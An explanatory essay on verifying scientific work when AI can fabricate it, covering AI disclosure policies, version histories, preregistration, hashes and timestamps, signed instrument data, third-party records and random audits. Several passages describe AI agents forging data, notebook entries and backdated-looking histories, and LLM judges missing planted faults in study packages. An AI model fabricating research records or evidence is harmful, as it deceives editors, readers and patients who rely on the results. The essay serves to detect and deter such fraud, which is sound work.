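Much of the published evidence in wet-lab work, which uses physical samples and chemicals, consists of images, and these are still difficult to check automatically. In *THEMIS* (2026), a test of how well models find image fraud in papers, GPT-5 scored 36% at locating the manipulated area in artificial examples and 33% in real ones. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may do better. Raw instrument files give a checker more to work with than finished figures, for the reasons Frolov and Kravchenko give. A frozen sample that another laboratory can test is better still, though few journals could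 arrange that routinely.

Clinical trials have the widest gap between the effort of doing the work and the effort of faking it. A real trial can take years and cost millions, while a plausible table of patients may take one prompt. Asking for the underlying medical reports adds limited protection. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts telling machine-written reports from human ones were right 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A trained classifier was right 98% of the time, but hospitals may also use LLMs to write up real patients, so machine wording would not show that a patient was invented.

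A checker can therefore still tell real work from invented work by regenerating its artefacts or comparing them with an independent original. This works for formal proofs, simulations small enough to rerun and analyses of official public data. Large sets of raw instrument files are still good evidence, but probably less so each year. Many journals that asked for data would receive a tidy spreadsheet from a laboratory or a clinic, which is now very weak evidence that anyone took the measurements. To check that, an editor needs something the authors could not have made alone, such as a hospital's records or a file that an instrument signed and dated when it took the reading.

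## Provenance records: showing when and how the work was done

Provenance records, such as hospital records and signed instrument files, are evidence of where data, code or text came from, when, and who changed it. They document a result's history, whereas reproducibility means that someone else can compute the result again. Results computed from invented blood pressure readings can be perfectly reproducible, and an honest result with a complete history can still fail to reproduce, for instance because it relied on an online model that has since changed.

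A reviewer can also rerun an analysis without learning what the code did. Wonsil, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Reproducibility Bar*, describe a system that reproduces machine-learning results automatically, so a reviewer could confirm a reported result without checking that the model matches the one in the paper. They suggest using provenance data to help reviewers understand an analysis as well as repeat it.

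A record's strength as evidence depends mostly on who could have forged it. Authors can write a false disclosure statement on their own, but they would have to deceive or recruit hospital staff to fake a hospital's records.

### What authors disclose

An author's own statement of how they used AI is the weakest provenance record. Most leading journals ask for one. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), whose analysis also appeared in *PNAS*, classified the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

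Few authors seem to comply with rules on disclosing AI use. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then their estimate of AI use was roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosure rate.

The gap overstates how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Their method also can't distinguish polishing, which many journals exempt, from generated text. But these corrections would have to be very large to close a gap of 40 to 1. Two thirds of the papers with a disclosure were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of journals had one, so there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.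 This comparison is rough because some journals publish more papers than others.

COPE's position statement, *Authorship and AI tools*, requires authors to disclose in the methods or a similar section any AI they used for writing, images, data collection or analysis. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wants them to name the tool and its purpose (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*). In August 2025, COPE also began recommending retraction for undisclosed AI involvement, as a form of misrepresentation (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). If journals applied this to every article with traces of AI, they would have to retract a sizeable share of recent papers. But Glynn (2024) collected 768 published examples of undeclared AI use and found that publishers had corrected very few.

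Some authors hide their AI use, and others don't know what to report. In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they should disclose and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). One respondent, unsure what to disclose, admitted making sure any AI use was undetectable.

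A group supported by COPE is drafting a common standard. Its July 2026 draft would have authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", sorted into 18 tasks from idea generation to editing (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*). They would generally not have to mention spell checking or polishing. The group is also considering whether to require a statement from authors who have nothing to report. At present, a missing statement may mean that the authors used no AI, used it only for small things, hid it, or never thought about it. A final draft, the "Vancouver Standard", is due in late 2026 or early 2027 (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026, *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*).

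Glynn would remove the exemption for light editing because it has no clear boundary. He also rejects the idea that authors who don't disclose are merely being cautious, telling The Scientist, "I would describe it as a lie" (*AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). But an exemption at least spares authors from reporting something that nearly everyone does and that is weak evidence of whether the work is sound.

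Even an honest author may get the statement wrong. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which, after one week, people misremembered which ideas and passages had come from an AI. Their memory declined most when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Papers take months to write, and only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey kept records of their AI use.

### Version histories

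A version history is more reliable than memory because software saves it while the author works. When the NeurIPS chairs let some authors of position papers appeal against rejection, they asked for a link to an online copy with its version history, marked at three points: before the authors used AI, just after the AI's most substantive edits, and at submission. Authors also had to show that the AI's edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default.

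An ordinary document history shows when a paragraph appeared, but often not where it came from. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that records typing, pasting and any use of its own AI assistant, then issues a digitally signed certificate. The signature lets readers check that nobody has altered the signed parts of the certificate. The certificate can't show that the writer composed the words, because she could have typed them out from a chatbot on her phone.

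An AI agent can also operate the editor and type the text itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a detector that analyzes keystroke rhythm and editing patterns, and they report that it could distinguish people from OpenAI's Codex agent in a controlled test. But this detector also has false positives, and agents could learn to type more like people. Some people who tested the editor as writers were also uneasy about such detailed recording.

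Programmers usually keep the history of their code in Git, which stores snapshots with dates and messages. The dates come from the programmer's own computer, so an agent can create a year of plausible snapshots in minutes. If the authors uploaded their work to a hosting service as they worked, its record of when each upload arrived is much better evidence, because the authors don't control the service's clock.

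### Plans registered in advance

Version histories show how a paper developed, but an author can still try forty analyses and write up one. Preregistration is meant to reveal this by having researchers deposit their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a registry that dates the file, ideally before they collect any data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, made this comparison for a psychology experiment. The plan included linear regressions, which the blogger could not find in the experiment's results.

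Such mismatches are common. According to *A manifesto for reproducible science* from 2017, one project on clinical trials found that only 13% reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. In sports science, more than two thirds of preregistered articles included hypotheses that were not in the plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration* suggests that referees are not checking for them, citing a study of 201 preregistered PLOS articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration. A change of plan can be sensible, for example when the data violate an assumption, but readers need to know about it. An LLM could compare the plan with the paper for every submission and list the differences for an editor to check.

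The registry's date also doesn't prove that the plan came before the study. Someone can finish the study first and register the plan afterwards, which Xiao, Hartmann and colleagues define in a glossary as PARKing, preregistering after results are known. This is especially easy with public data such as NHANES, since an agent can test every pair of factor and condition before its user registers one. One remedy is to register before getting access to the data. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* demonstrates this with a Norwegian study of mothers, fathers and children. If the organisation holding the data records when it released them, a reader can compare that date with the registration date.

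For a registered report, the journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided they follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. In a comparison cited by *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 56% of the primary outcomes in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

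When publication is guaranteed, researchers have less reason to search for a significant result. They could still invent the data to avoid the work of collecting them. In a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2026 meeting, Maziarz argues that they could also plan an analysis likely to contradict earlier studies and so interest a good journal.

AI agents need a stricter plan because they can run many experiments without anyone watching. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose a "study contract" that lists the data, comparisons, metrics and runs, which a person approves before the agent starts. If the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24.

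Waks and Glocker tested the idea on eight pairs of study packages, one sound and one with a planted fault. Eighteen LLM judges saw the packages without the contracts. When a fault contradicted something else in the package, such as a claim of general validity backed only by internal tests, 16 to 18 of the judges flagged it. Only one judge noticed when the agent had left out a required results file, and only two noticed a missing statement of how the data were split. A simple program with the contract caught all eight faults. The comparison favours the program, because Waks and Glocker wrote the faults and gave the program the rule for each one. But a judge is unlikely to notice a missing file without a list of what the package should contain.

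### Notebooks, hashes and timestamps

Many laboratories now record their daily work in electronic notebooks. A good electronic notebook logs who made each entry and when, and keeps the old version if someone edits it. The US Food and Drug Administration requires time-stamped audit trails for electronic records in the work it regulates. An LLM can write eighteen months of convincing entries in an afternoon, including failed runs and equipment faults, but it can't backdate them on a server that another company runs. A notebook is therefore better evidence if an outside company runs the server than if someone in the laboratory can change the server's clock.

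A laboratory can get similar protection for any file by publishing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit in the file gives a very different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible strings, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

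Suppose a laboratory finishes measuring its 200 patients on 3 March and publishes a hash of the raw data file that day. Two years later, it publishes its paper along with the data. Anyone can compute the file's hash again. If it matches the published one, the file existed by 3 March and nobody has changed it since, so the laboratory can't have removed patients whose data didn't fit after seeing the results.

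The hash shows that the file was made no later than 3 March, but not exactly when, or that the measurements are real. If someone had an LLM invent the 200 patients on 2 March, the hash would still match. It also doesn't show that this was the only file. A dishonest laboratory could publish the hashes of ten invented datasets and later release the one with the best result. A public log of all the laboratory's hashes would reveal the other nine, and an editor could ask what they were.

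The date also has to be reliable, because a laboratory could backdate a page on its own website. To get a trusted timestamp, the laboratory sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. The service never sees the data, so this also works for confidential files. But someone could work out the contents of a very small file, such as one patient's blood pressure, by hashing every plausible reading until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

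*Traxia* (2026) similarly criticizes proposals to store papers on a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter, because a stored paper can still omit how its authors reached their conclusions. It would therefore require a record of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. But if an agent writes that record, it may be as unreliable as the agent's paper.

### Data that the instrument signs

A timestamp would be more convincing if it came from the machine that took the reading. An instrument can hold its own secret key and sign each file when recording it. If someone edits the file later, the signature no longer matches. A forger would have to extract the key or feed the instrument false input, rather than just edit a spreadsheet.

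Some cameras already sign news photographs, but in 2025 someone used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Signing still seems to be rare on laboratory instruments, many of which stay in use for decades. A journal that required signed files today would exclude most honest laboratories.

A signature also covers only what reaches the sensor. A researcher could use a blood pressure monitor that signs its readings on one healthy volunteer 200 times and label the readings as 200 patients. Waks and Glocker point out more generally that a record can be intact without being a truthful observation. Their scheme works only if the agent cannot change how observations enter the record.

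### Records that someone else holds

To show that there were 200 patients, the authors need evidence from people who dealt with those patients. A hospital has records of appointments, a pharmacy has records of what it dispensed, and a separate laboratory may have tested the blood samples. A forger would have to invent all of this evidence, and could be caught if someone contacted the hospital, pharmacy or laboratory to check.

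Michael LaCour's study of how conversations with canvassers change people's views on gay marriage failed in this way. Other researchers noticed odd patterns in his data, and the survey company he said had collected them told the researchers it did not know the project. LaCour could not have written the company's answer himself. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* lists the study as one of two well-known falsification cases that came to light because investigators had access to the original data.

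Ethics approvals and trial registrations are weaker evidence, because both normally come before the work. An editor can ask the ethics committee whether it approved the trial. A denial would be very informative, but a confirmation shows only that someone planned a trial. Medical journals that follow ICMJE's recommendations expect researchers to register a trial by the time the first participant joins, as Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains. A paper mill can also register an imaginary trial, but it must do so well before it sells the paper.

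The third party also has to be independent. A drug company that pays for a trial and holds the data has an interest in the result, and academic authors may not have full access to the data. ICMJE (2026) updated its recommendations in January with a section on authors' access to data.

### Standards for recording the chain

These records are more useful if software can connect them, so that a reader can trace a number in a paper back to the original measurement. W3C PROV, a general standard from 2013, describes history using entities, activities and agents. For example, it can record that a named student (an agent) ran a script (an activity) on a particular raw file (an entity) to produce a results table (another entity). RO-Crate packages a folder of research files with a machine-readable description of what each file is, who made it and which software produced it. C2PA attaches a signed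 history to a single file, usually a photograph or video, and supporting tools can add each edit to that history.

Adoption in research is patchy. Workflow systems such as Galaxy, which many biologists use to run analyses, can export a run as an RO-Crate. C2PA has spread mainly through cameras and image software. Few journals seem to require any of the three, although an AEA-style README contains much of the same information in prose. Developers are also proposing new systems for AI agents. *Symposium* (2026) keeps a permanent shared history of what a research group's agents did, separate from the agents. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) lists a September 2026 proposal by Watts for research provenance records. The proposal has no official standing with the IETF, the body that sets internet standards.

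A provenance record in a standard format can still be false. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is accurate or complete. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) distinguishes knowing how researchers produced a claim from knowing how well the evidence supports it, and proposes a separate record of each claim's evidence, assumptions and risks.

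### Forged histories, private data and small laboratories

The most serious objection is that an AI agent can fabricate the record of the work along with the data. It can write consistent drafts, notebook entries, code snapshots and e-mails, so editors should give little weight to a folder of such files that arrives with the manuscript. But the agent can't create a past date in someone else's records. For example, a paper mill that gets an order in June can't obtain an independent timestamp from the previous January.

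Mills could prepare for a timestamp requirement by timestamping thousands of invented datasets now and selling them later, since hashing takes seconds. The requirement would stop hurried forgers and people who alter real data after seeing the results, but it would not stop a patient mill for long. Records from hospitals, sample suppliers and survey companies are the most likely to stay useful, because these organisations took part in the work and know something about it firsthand.

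Confidential records can still be checked without being made public. A hospital can confirm that it treated 200 patients under a given protocol without naming them, and an auditor with permission can inspect the records on site. The authors can publish a hash of the confidential file they analysed, so that the auditor can check that the file on site is the same one. These checks take time and require agreements with the hospital, and journals could not arrange them for every paper.

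The burden would also be heavier for small laboratories. A large trial already employs people to monitor its data, while a laboratory of three may have a shared computer and a paper notebook. Weaver and colleagues say that a global disclosure standard should not be harder to follow for researchers with little infrastructure, and the same should apply to provenance requirements. Journals could ask everyone for records that are easy to produce, such as dated uploads and hashes, and accept photographs of notebook pages. Signed instrument data and outside monitors make sense mainly where a false result could injure someone.

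### Fields with few artefacts

Philosophers and literary historians who have no data or code to show can still record how they wrote a paper. The appendix to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes how the author supplied the argument, had Claude models draft the sections in separate conversations, and decided which text to keep. An earlier version lists in detail the files and the six phases of writing. *Who Wrote This?* explains which early ideas and passages came from GPT-5.6 Pro and what its author rewrote or corrected.

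Such accounts help readers give credit fairly, but readers can judge a philosophical argument without them. Provenance matters more in interpretive work that depends on sources. A historian can give the archive reference for a letter she quotes and include a photograph of it, and an anthropologist can deposit interview recordings with an archive that restricts access.

An editor can also question the author. *Who Wrote This?* contrasts a detector, which has only a finished text, with the questioner in Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question in light of the last answer. An author who can't explain why she chose an example, or how her argument would apply to a new one, probably doesn't understand the paper. A short call would be practical for accepted papers, but it should not become a test of spoken English, and an author who answers well may only have prepared well. The call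 can show whether she understands the work, but not whether an experiment took place.

### Auditing a random sample

Journals don't need to check every paper's records if authors know theirs may be checked. A journal could require authors to keep their records, then choose a few accepted papers at random and examine those thoroughly. The auditor might compare raw files with their timestamps, call the hospital where a study took place, and ask to see the instrument used.

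Let *a* be the share of papers the journal audits and *d* the chance that an audit exposes a fraudulent one. If an author gains *G* from a fraudulent paper that gets through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it, fraud does not pay on average when

*ad* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the paper's value to the author, *ad* has to exceed 10%. If audits expose 80% of frauds, the journal would have to audit just over one paper in eight. At an assumed $3,000 per audit, that is about $375 per accepted paper, half of what the AEA pays to rerun each paper's code. The formula assumes that authors weigh the risk carefully, but someone who needs a publication to keep a job may take it anyway.

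Audits work better against paper mills than against individuals. If a journal audits 5% of papers and exposes 80% of the frauds among them, an author with one invented paper has a 4% chance of being caught. A mill with 100 papers in the journal has a 98% chance of having at least one exposed, and the editors can then look for others with the same features. COPE's guidelines let editors retract such papers in a batch and offer a fresh review to authors who were not involved in the fraud.

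Random audits would also give the journal a direct estimate of how often the reported work was not done. The estimate would be rough at first. If 50 audits found no fraud, as many as 5.8% of papers might still contain fraud that an audit could detect. Because the journal would choose papers by lottery, an author's chance of an audit would not depend on her prose style or first language, whereas it might if the journal used a detector to choose them.

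Authors would have to know the rule before they began the work. The NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories that their policy had not required anyone to keep, and a journal that did the same would punish people for poor record-keeping. The journal would also need permission in advance to contact the hospital or survey company, since neither has any duty to answer an editor's questions.
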